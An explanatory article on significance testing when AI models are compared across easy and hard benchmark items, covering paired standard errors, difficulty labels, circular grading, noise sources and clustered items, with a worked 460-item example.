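# Statistical significance when AI models are compared across tasks of differing difficulty

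## The questions a comparison across difficulty levels can answer

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a rule for scoring the answer. A benchmark study runs several models on the same questions and compares the share each gets right. Many studies also sort the questions by difficulty and conclude, for instance, that a larger model's advantage disappears on hard questions, or that difficulty has no effect on the comparison.

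Every score rests on a limited number of questions, and other questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. A significance test is the conventional way to judge whether a difference is larger than this variation would readily produce. Non-significant results are harder to interpret, because they can occur either when difficulty has no effect or when the study had too few questions to detect the effect.

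An item is one scored question or problem. A task is a set of items of the same kind, such as a benchmark or part of one. A difficulty level is a group of items or tasks that a study labels as equally hard. These terms vary between publications. For example, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a single question a "test item", one attempt at it a "trial" and the whole set an "evaluation". That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

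### An example with 460 items

Suppose a small and a large language model each answer 400 easy items and 60 hard ones, once per item. The numbers are invented.

| Items | Both right | Only the small model right | Only the large model right | Neither right | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy | 308 | 12 | 44 | 36 | 80% | 88% |
| 60 hard | 14 | 4 | 10 | 32 | 30% | 40% |

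The small model's easy score is 320 of 400, which is the 308 items both models got right plus the 12 that only the small model got right. The other three scores add up the same way.

Such a table requires a record of which model got which item right, and published results seldom include one. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that leaderboards mostly release aggregated scores, from which nobody can recover the four counts. The table needs a column for items that only the small model gets right because real data contain such items. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) covers 31 models and 1,485 problems, and the small models were more accurate than the large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%).

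### Estimates, errors and tests

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions, and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. On this view, the small model's 80% estimates its success rate on easy questions in general. Someone could also care only about these 400 questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy", and adds that evaluators often report a single figure without making clear which they mean. A claim about hard tasks in general includes error from the selection of items, which a claim about exactly these 60 hard items does not. Most conclusions about difficulty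 concern the wider population, since few people are interested in 60 particular problems.

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the small model on the easy items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 76% to 84%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that valid 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated applications on average, but any one interval either contains it or does not. The gap between two models also has a standard error. When both models answer the same items, analysts can compute a paired standard error from the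 item-by-item differences.

A null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that a difference is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from what the null hypothesis predicts as the observed data, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value may also come from the failure of an assumption other than the null hypothesis, for example when researchers ran several analyses and presented the one with the smallest p-value. By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower.

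A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. A false negative, or Type II error, is a non-significant result when the null hypothesis is false. The cut-off of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% of the tests in which the null hypothesis is true, provided the other assumptions hold. It doesn't limit false negatives, whose frequency depends on the size of the true difference and the number of items in the study. A small study can miss a modest difference most of the time.

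Significance testing has two origins that do not fit together very well. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), Ronald Fisher meant the p-value to measure the evidence in a particular case, whereas Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule with known long-run error rates. Current practice blends the two, and trained people often misread the results. The paper reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of those studies, participants were given six false statements about a significant result, and 80% of the methodology instructors got at least one wrong.

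The misreading most relevant to claims about difficulty is taking a non-significant result to mean "no effect". Among Australian university students, 39% made this mistake when they saw the outcome of a test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. The two formats contain closely related information. A 95% interval contains all the values that a test would fail to reject at the 0.05 cut-off, so when a gap is non-significant, the interval shows the reader zero and usually many other values as well.

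Miller compares two invented models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", on three real benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, whose 2,500 questions are 250 problems in several languages. Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks, but only the MATH gap is significant, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would therefore lean towards Galleon as the better model overall. That conclusion seems too strong, because the non-significant gaps don't show that the models are tied on HumanEval and MGSM. The intervals there extend to leads for Dreadnought of 7.2 and 6.1 points, both larger than any Galleon lead in the MATH interval.

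### Three claims and the quantity behind each

"Difficulty matters" can mean several things, and a study may have good evidence for one and none for another. Each claim is clearer when written as a quantity to estimate. Here *S* and *L* are the true success rates of the small and large models on easy or hard items.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Estimate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks get lower scores | *S*(easy) − *S*(hard), and likewise for *L* | 50 points for the small model, 48 for the large |
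| One model beats another on a given task | *L* − *S* on that task: the gap | 8 points on easy items, 10 on hard |
| The gap between the models changes with difficulty | [*L*(hard) − *S*(hard)] − [*L*(easy) − *S*(easy)] | 10 − 8 = 2 points |

Statisticians call the quantity in the bottom row an interaction. Its terms can be rearranged as [*S*(easy) − *S*(hard)] − [*L*(easy) − *L*(hard)], which is the small model's drop in score minus the large model's. The result is still 50 − 48 = 2 points. So "the large model's lead grows on hard items" and "the small model's score drops more on hard items" are the same claim.

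None of the three claims follows from the others. Both models could lose exactly 50 points on the hard items, in which case difficulty would have a very large effect on scores and none on the gap. The large model could be ahead by the same margin at both difficulty levels. Or the two models could tie on easy items and differ on hard ones, so that the gap changes with difficulty. The phrase "difficulty has no effect" is therefore ambiguous. In the example, where both models lose about half the scale, it would be clearly false of the scores but could plausibly be true of the gap.

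Authors move with little warning from claiming that scores fall with difficulty to claiming that they fall more for some models than for others. *CANVAS* (2025), a benchmark on which vision-language models produce user-interface designs with design tools, labels the 15% of designs with the most elements as hard and the rest as standard. Its appendix shows that designs with more elements get lower values of SSIM, a measure of image similarity (correlation −0.274, p < 0.01). It then singles out Gemini-2.5-Pro for a stronger decrease in SSIM. That model's score fell from 0.788 on standard designs to 0.698 on hard ones, while that of Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 0.748 to 0.670. The gap between the two models therefore shrank by 0.012, but the paper gives no standard error or test for this comparison. The significant correlation doesn't support the claim about differences between models, because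 it measures how scores fall with difficulty in general. On another measure, BLIP, four of the five models did better on the hard designs than on the standard ones, so even the claim that scores fall depends on the metric.

### Three tempting readings of the example

*Size helps only on easy tasks.* An analyst who tests the gap at each difficulty level separately may naturally reach this conclusion. The p-value is below 0.0001 for the easy items and, depending on the exact test, between 0.1 and 0.2 for the hard items, so the large model's advantage is significant only on the easy items.

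Another analyst tests directly whether the gap changes with difficulty. The estimated change is 2 points, with a p-value of about 0.75, which is far from significant. The analyst then reports that the benefit of size does not depend on difficulty.

*Size helps more on hard tasks.* Going by the scores alone, without a significance test, the larger model leads by 10 points on the hard items and 8 on the easy ones.

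These claims all come from the same 460 items, but at most one can be true, because each implies a different change in the gap between the models from easy to hard tasks. The change is negative if size helps only on easy tasks, zero if difficulty makes no difference, and positive if size helps more on hard tasks. The comparison is also sensitive to a few hard items, since each is worth 1.7 points. If the large model had missed two of the ten hard items that it alone got right, its lead on hard tasks would have been 6.7 points, smaller than its lead on easy tasks.

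### How often benchmark papers test anything

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of how many benchmark papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The study began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Of those, 16.0% (about 71 articles) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that used a significance test is at most 16.0%, since a paper with error bars and no test also counts.

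Readers will look for effects of difficulty by comparing scores on subsets of items. The same review recorded whether a paper gave such scores, and the question put to reviewers used difficulty as its example. The answer was yes for 363 entries and no for 91, so about 80% were yes. That share is approximate because the entries total 454, slightly more than the 445 articles. The subsets could also be topics or languages. Still, if about 80% of papers print subset scores and only 16% have any measure of uncertainty, more than six in ten must print subset scores without one.

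The 16% figure is somewhat uncertain. A single primary reviewer coded most of the papers for Bean and colleagues, and agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and anything after 2024. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, still used the figure in September 2026 to describe the field, and found that almost none of the tools for small-scale evaluations quantify uncertainty.

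Neighbouring fields do better, though the counts measure different things. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found significance tests in 46 of 101 studies. Only 28 of the 46 corrected for running many tests, and the median number of tests was 24. In research on machine learning with graphs, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% since 2022. A standard deviation in such papers usually describes the spread over repeated runs, not the uncertainty due to the choice of items.

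## What makes one task harder than another

The 60 hard items in the example are assumed to be hard. In a real study, researchers have to decide which items count as hard, and they can do this in several ways.

| Grade of difficulty | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Writer's label | How hard the person or program that wrote the item expected it to be |
| Human success rate | The share of a group of people who get the item right |
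| Human completion time | How long a skilled person needs |
| Theoretical complexity | How fast the necessary computation grows as instances of the problem get larger |
| Number of steps | How many actions a solution needs, or how many a certain model took |
| Model pass rate | The share of attempts by certain models that succeed |

Only pass rates directly measure how difficult a task is for models. The other grades are proxies, and evidence from 2026 suggests that some of them are poor ones.

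### Labels from question writers

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions, and its writers labelled each question by how hard they thought it was. In February 2026 NIST used a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of 22 language models, then compared these estimates with the labels. The two were weakly related. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level all had about the same median difficulty. The subject mattered more, since chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions.

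NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people. The narrow range of the labels probably contributes too, because even the lowest of the three describes a hard question. A study that split GPQA-Diamond by these labels would compare groups that are about equally hard for the models, and could easily find no effect of difficulty.

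Terminal benchmarks, in which an AI agent solves problems by typing commands into a computer, show a similar weakness. Each problem is a single scored item, though the benchmarks' papers call it a task. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, November 2026) audited 734 items from six datasets and compared difficulty labels with published pass rates for every item that had both. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that harder labels always went with lower pass rates, and 0 would mean no relation.

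| Origin of the label | Dataset | Source of the pass rates | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set during automatic generation | TMax, SETA, RST | One or two models per dataset | −0.07 to −0.11 |
| Recorded in the task files | TerminalWorld | Eight models | None |
| Rated by the human author of the item | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 15 leaderboard submissions | −0.46 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common. That share is about 1% at best for the generated labels and 21% for the human authors' ratings. Huang and colleagues point out that a generated label records the difficulty someone requested, which may not match the difficulty of the resulting task.

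The comparison somewhat favours the human authors, because their labels were compared with an average over 15 submissions, which is less noisy than one model's pass rate. Noise lowers the correlation with any label. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the TerminalWorld labels failed to predict results from eight models. The generated labels do contain some information, since pass rates in those datasets fall mainly at the hardest level, but few items are in that level.

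### How long people take

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades software problems by how long people take to complete them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each problem under generally the same instructions as the AI agents. The grade is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a grade of two hours. The professionals have little context for each problem, and METR thinks the grades probably overstate how long an expert would need.

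METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents new evaluations of public models. It adds more open-ended problems and problems that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the long problems are estimates.

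The time humans take to solve a problem does not always predict how difficult it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve from human time to difficulty for AI, using the results of 26 models on METR's earlier suite of 228 problems. The relation was strong overall, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A study that used 3-minute problems as its easy level and 20-minute problems as its hard level would therefore have hardly any difference in difficulty between the two. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work in other domains, including video understanding, where human time predicted AI success poorly.

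Even where tasks that take experts longer are harder for models on average, individual tasks can differ widely from that pattern. METR reports that among problems that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

The human times used to grade difficulty contain errors. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 problems had no valid human measurement, so METR used an expert's value. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long problems more often have "guesstimated" times, so the hardest problems tend to have the least reliable labels. METR's averages also leave out failed attempts, so a problem that one person in four solves in an hour gets the same grade as one that everyone solves in an hour. When the blogger ErnestScribbler took failures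 into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the human time for problems that models solve half the time rose by 28–47%.

Human success rates do count failures, but estimating them precisely takes many participants. About four people typically attempt each METR problem, and a success rate from four attempts has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. The rate also depends heavily on who takes part. For example, every programmer in a sample may fail a chemistry question that all the chemists answer correctly.

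### Steps and theoretical complexity

Step counts are easy to collect because every agent leaves a record of its actions, but they also depend on how each model works. In Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues' *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted 100 software changes, and the median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166. The model with the fewest steps had the second-highest score. Within each model, the correlation between a run's steps and its score was between −0.15 and +0.17, so long runs scored about as well as short ones.

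Huang and colleagues propose a better count for terminal problems, which separates a problem's work (the number of operations it needs) from its depth (the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command). To estimate depth, they tell an agent that it has at most 1, 2, 3, 5 or more turns and record the smallest limit under which it succeeds. On 88 problems from TMax, a Gemini model took a median of 8 turns when it was given no limit, but the median depth was 1. Another model could send all the commands at once without reading any output.

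Among solved items from the two human-curated datasets, other models had lower pass rates on items with greater depth (a correlation of −0.31 after controlling for work). After controlling for depth, the number of turns had no detectable correlation with pass rates (+0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.26), though the interval doesn't rule out a modest one.

Theoretical complexity grades a family of problems by how the necessary computation grows with their size or, for networks of agents, by how many rounds of communication the agents need, so it doesn't depend on how any particular model behaves. But it usually concerns worst cases and large instances, so it can mislead about the difficulty of the items in a benchmark. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is a hard problem in general, yet with five cities there are only 12 routes to compare. Multiplication is easy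 in theory, but multiplying two 200-digit numbers by the school method takes 40,000 single-digit multiplications.

### How mislabelling hides an effect

When some difficulty labels are wrong, each group contains items that belong in the other, so the groups become more alike. Suppose a study has equal numbers of easy and hard items, the true scores are the same as in the running example, and 30% of the labels at each level are swapped at random.

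The group labelled easy is now 70% easy and 30% hard, so the small model's expected score on it is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65%. The group labelled hard has the opposite mixture, which gives 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45%. The expected score drops by 20 points between the groups, although the true drop is 50. The large model's expected scores are 73.6% and 54.4%, so it leads by 8.6 points on the items labelled easy and 9.4 on those labelled hard. Its lead grows by 0.8 points instead of 2.

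Unequal groups make this worse. With 400 easy and 60 hard items, 120 easy items move into the hard group and 18 hard items move out. The group labelled hard then has 162 items, of which 74% are easy.

| Quantity, in points | Correct labels | 30% swapped, equal groups | 30% swapped, 400 easy and 60 hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's drop in score | 50 | 20 | 9.9 |
| Large model's drop in score | 48 | 19.2 | 9.5 |
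| Gap on items labelled easy | 8 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Gap on items labelled hard | 10 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Change in the gap | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Every effect of difficulty shrinks by the same factor, which is the share of truly easy items in the group labelled easy minus their share in the group labelled hard. This factor is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for equal groups and 0.94 − 0.74 = 0.2 for the example, where an important true change of 15 points in the gap would appear as only 3 points. The standard error of the change also falls, from 6.4 to 3.8 points, because the group labelled hard has grown, but the effect shrinks proportionally much more.

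This calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how the models perform on particular items. If writers mislabel mostly borderline items, the loss is smaller. If they tend to call an item hard because it exposes a weakness of one type of model, the error can bias the result in either direction.

### Grading items by the models' own results

Pass rates measure difficulty without relying on human judgement, but they depend on which model is tested, because an item can be hard for one strong model and manageable for another. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' benchmark, the two leading models' scores on the 100 items had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 items, with one model ahead on eight and the other on six.

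The worst choice is to grade items with the same runs that the study then analyses. The 400 easy items of the example show why. An analyst who wants to divide them further could call an item "harder" if the small model got it wrong, or if the large model did. From the counts given earlier:

| Whose answers supply the grade | Large model's lead on "easier" items | Large model's lead on "harder" items |
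|---|---|---|
| The small model's | −3.8 points (320 items) | +55 points (80 items) |
| The large model's | +12.5 points (352 items) | −25 points (48 items) |

When a study compares a small and a large model, it may grade items as easier if one of the two models answers them correctly and harder if it doesn't. By definition, that model scores 100% on the easier items and 0% on the harder ones. This is largely why the same data seem to show that size helps enormously on harder items when the grades come from the small model's answers, but hurts on them when the grades come from the large model's.

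Part of this is regression to the mean. A model may fail an item through bad luck and succeed on a new run, so items picked for their low scores will tend to score higher next time. The increase is smaller when the model is more consistent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when AI models attempted the same METR problem several times, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. Luck would have only a modest effect on such results, but it would still bias a comparison.

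The formula used to measure performance can also make a comparison circular. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (*ChatGPT*, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 25 language tasks and concluded that its loss was greater on harder ones. They defined a task's difficulty as 100% minus the best existing system's score, and ChatGPT's loss as its shortfall from that score divided by the score itself. The correlation between difficulty and loss was 0.46. But a 10-point shortfall counts as a loss of 11% when the best score is 90% and 20% when it is 50%, so the division alone makes losses look larger on hard tasks. If loss is measured in points instead, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.21, and with 25 tasks the 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.6. Errors in the best score have the opposite effect, lowering the correlation, because an inflated score makes a task look easier and ChatGPT's loss larger.

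The remedy is to grade difficulty using different data from the data used to compare models. If each model has five runs per item, two can be used for grading and three for the comparison. Separate runs prevent the same chance results from affecting both, but the items graded as hard still include those on which the grading model is unusually weak. Grading with models outside the comparison solves both problems, provided they aren't closely related to any model being compared.

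Huang and colleagues did not use the difficulty ratings on TerminalWorld's website because those come from pass rates. They measured depth with two models, but used only one model's measurements when the other was among the four whose pass rates they wanted to predict. They also considered that a model might fail by chance even with enough turns, which would raise the measured depth of unreliable items. Among items that the main measuring model had passed in both of its unlimited runs, the correlation between depth and pass rates was still about −0.4.

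Difficulty for separate models is only a proxy for difficulty for the two in the study, so some dilution returns. That is usually better than circular grading, because random dilution weakens a real effect, while circular grading can produce a large effect where none exists.

### A null result with a doubtful label

A study may find no significant change in the gap between models from its easy level to its hard level because the gap is constant, because there are too few items, or because the labels don't sort the items by difficulty well enough to show a change. Adding more items with equally bad labels would narrow the confidence interval around an underestimate of the change, making the study look more convincing without making it more informative about difficulty.

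Authors can partly check whether mislabelled difficulty is hiding a change in the gap between models by looking at how far scores fall from the easy level to the hard one. Random mislabelling shrinks the fall in scores and the change in the gap by the same factor. In the running example, the small model's score falls by 50 points. The true fall cannot exceed 100, so mislabelling has at most halved the effects. Ignoring sampling error, the observed 2-point change in the gap therefore reflects a true change of at most 4 points. If the score had fallen by only 5 points, the true change could be as large as 40 points. When scores barely differ between the labelled levels, finding no change in the gap is therefore only weak evidence that difficulty doesn't affect it.

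A label that doesn't measure difficulty for models can still support a narrower claim. For example, someone who assigns work by how long it would take a person could use a finding that the gap between two models is the same on 10-minute and 5-hour problems. That finding should be stated in terms of human completion time, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for models.

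## How uncertain a score or a gap is on one task

Scores have random error even when the difficulty labels are correct. In the running example, the standard errors are three to four times as large on the hard items as on the easy ones. Most of the difference comes from having only 60 hard items, and some from their difficulty.

### One model's score

The standard error of a score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), follows from the variance of a single item's score. That score is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its mean is *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result.

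Difficulty affects the standard error through *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. With 100 items, the standard error is 5 points at a score of 50%, 4 at 80%, 3 at 90% and 1 at 99%.

The small model's standard error is 2.0 points on the easy items and 5.9 on the hard ones. Having 60 items instead of 400 multiplies the error by √(400/60), or 2.6, and scoring 30% instead of 80% multiplies it by √(0.21/0.16), or 1.15. The large model's standard errors are 1.6 and 6.3 points. Even harder items could lower the hard-task error, though. If the small model scored 5% on the 60 items, its standard error would be only 2.8 points.

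The formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) applies only to items scored right or wrong. When items can earn partial credit, the variance has to be calculated from the individual scores. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for partial-credit scores too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

### Which items, and which answers

A model's score can differ from its true success rate because the benchmark happens to contain easier or harder items than usual, or because the model answers the same item differently from one attempt to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of variation "data noise" and the second "prediction noise".

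Let *x* be the model's probability of success on one item. The data variance is the variance of *x* across items, and the prediction variance is the average of *x*(1 − *x*). With one attempt per item, they add up to *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *x*(1 − *x*) is *p* minus the average of *x*², and the variance of *x* is the average of *x*² minus *p*², so the *x*² terms cancel. The usual standard error therefore includes both kinds of noise, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

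Two extreme cases show the difference between prediction noise and data noise when models score 80% on 400 items. The first model has an 80% chance of solving each item, so all its noise is prediction noise. The second always solves 80% of the items and never solves the rest, so all its noise is data noise. With one attempt per item, both have a standard error of 2 points. With five attempts per item, the standard error falls to 0.9 points for the first model but stays at 2 points for the second.

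Averaging *K* attempts on each of *n* items gives a standard error of √((data variance + prediction variance/*K*)/*n*). Miller gives an example where the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the prediction variance twice the data variance. Two attempts per item then cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because they reduce only the prediction variance, whereas adding items reduces the contribution of both variance terms.

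Analysts who have several attempts per item should average them within each item and then compute the standard error across items. Treating five attempts on 400 items as 2,000 independent results would give the consistent model a standard error of 0.9 points, less than half the true value. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of 394 problems in single-cell gene analysis, averages each model's three attempts at every problem and computes the confidence interval from the 394 averages.

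Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can reduce prediction noise with less computation than repeated attempts, but Miller advises against it unless the low-temperature model is the one of interest. For example, if a model's success probabilities on true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model then always gives its likelier answer and each probability becomes 0 or 1. The total variance for a single attempt is still 1/4, but more attempts no longer reduce it. If the probabilities instead run from 1/3 to 1, the expected score also rises from 67% to 75%. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8, data noise was larger at 0.2, and the total was about the same.

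For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the score. This eliminates prediction noise without changing the model's behaviour.

Some papers run a benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the overall score. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals on variation between runs, which doesn't reflect data noise because every run uses the same items. With few runs, the standard deviation is also a poor estimate of prediction noise. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate from the item-level results.

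If a model attempts each item only a few times, estimates of data noise come out too high, because the item averages still contain prediction noise, which makes the items look more different than they are. Subtracting the estimated prediction variance divided by *K*, the number of attempts per item, from the variance of the item averages corrects this. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang compared estimates of the data noise in gaps between models with values based on 1,000 answers per item. With five answers per item and no correction, the estimates were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled items.

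Tasks with the same average score can differ in how much of the variation comes from repeated attempts at the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. NIST reports that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". The models were more consistent on individual penguin questions, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to another. Repeated attempts would therefore improve the precision of the "Formal Fallacies" score more. They would add little precision to a single model's score on METR's software problems, where Nguyen and Fithian found that most sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures.

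### These 60 items or others like them

Data noise affects generalized accuracy but not benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of items. Wang's example of the latter is a driving test with public questions, where the learner needs to know exactly those questions.

Suppose data noise and prediction noise each make up half the variance in the small model's score on the hard task. The score's standard error then depends on the kind of accuracy and the number of attempts.

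| Attempts per item | Standard error for generalized accuracy | Standard error for benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 4.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 25 | 4.3 points | 0.8 points |
| No limit | 4.2 points | 0 |

The 50–50 split is an assumption. The running example has only one attempt per item, which is too few to calculate the split, so the smaller error for benchmark accuracy is unknown.

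This is why two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST observed for some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond. If both models in the running example always repeated their answers, the large model's 10-point lead would be exact for those 60 hard items, but its lead on another 60 hard items might be different, or there might be none.

NIST also found that a simple average with the usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. For claims about difficulty, it is a more serious mistake to use intervals for benchmark accuracy as if they were intervals for generalized accuracy. An author who runs two models enough times on 60 hard items can make the error bars for benchmark accuracy as narrow as desired, but they apply only to those items and not to hard tasks in general.

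### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far treat items as independent. In reading tests, several questions usually share one passage, forming a cluster, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Ten questions about one passage therefore contain less information than ten about different passages.

The clustered standard error accounts for similarity within clusters. For each ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* in the same cluster, the analyst calculates (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*), where *sᵢ* is the score on item *i* and *s̄* is the overall average. The analyst then sums these products, divides by *n*², adds the result to the square of the usual standard error, and takes the square root. If items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the usual one. Miller compared the two calculations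 using real results from Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Independent questions that would be equally precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | About 700 |

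The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures a model's score less precisely, because its questions come from fewer passages and their results are more strongly related.

When all clusters have *m* items and the correlation between scores in the same cluster is *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). A difficulty level with few items can lose a lot of precision this way. If the 60 hard items were five questions on each of 12 passages, with a correlation of 0.3, the small model's standard error would rise from 5.9 to 8.8 points.

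### The gap between two models

If two models answer different random sets of items, the standard error of the gap is √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂²), where *SE*₁ and *SE*₂ are the standard errors of their scores. In the running example this would be 2.6 points for the easy items and 8.7 for the hard ones.

But both models answered the same items, so the analyst can do better by comparing them item by item. Give an item a difference of +1 if only the large model gets it right, −1 if only the small model does, and 0 if they have the same result. Let *b* be the number of items that only the large model gets right and *c* the number that only the small model gets right. The average difference is the gap, *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*. The squared differences average (*b* + *c*)/*n*, so the variance of the differences is (*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*², and the paired standard error is

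√(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/*n*).

On the easy items, *b* is 44 and *c* is 12, so the variance is 56/400 − 0.08² = 0.1336. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.8 points. On the hard items, the variance is 14/60 − 0.10² = 0.2233, and the standard error is 6.1 points.

| Items | Gap | Unpaired standard error | Paired standard error | 95% interval from the paired error |
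|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy | 8 points | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 to 11.6 |
| 60 hard | 10 points | 8.7 | 6.1 | −2.0 to 22.0 |

Pairing halves the variance of the gap at both levels, which has the same effect here as doubling the number of items. It helps because the models tend to succeed on the same items, with a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. If a benchmark by chance contains unusually difficult items, both models lose points, so much of the effect on the gap cancels.

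If a paper doesn't report the paired standard error, readers can calculate it from the two models' standard errors and the correlation *r* between their item scores, as √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂² − 2*r* × *SE*₁ × *SE*₂). Miller asks authors to publish these correlations along with the gaps and their paired standard errors. Checking whether the two models' separate error bars overlap is a poor substitute. For two models with equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is twice as large as a paired test requires for significance.

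Wang measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The running example fits this pattern, with paired errors of 1.8 and 6.1 points and corresponding single-score errors of 1.6 to 2.0 and 5.9 to 6.3. The approximation assumes one attempt per item and two models with similar scores. It works less well on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing.

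Pairing and repeated attempts work well together because pairing cancels much of the data noise and averaging the attempts removes prediction noise. Wang illustrates this with typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest observed gap with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
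| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
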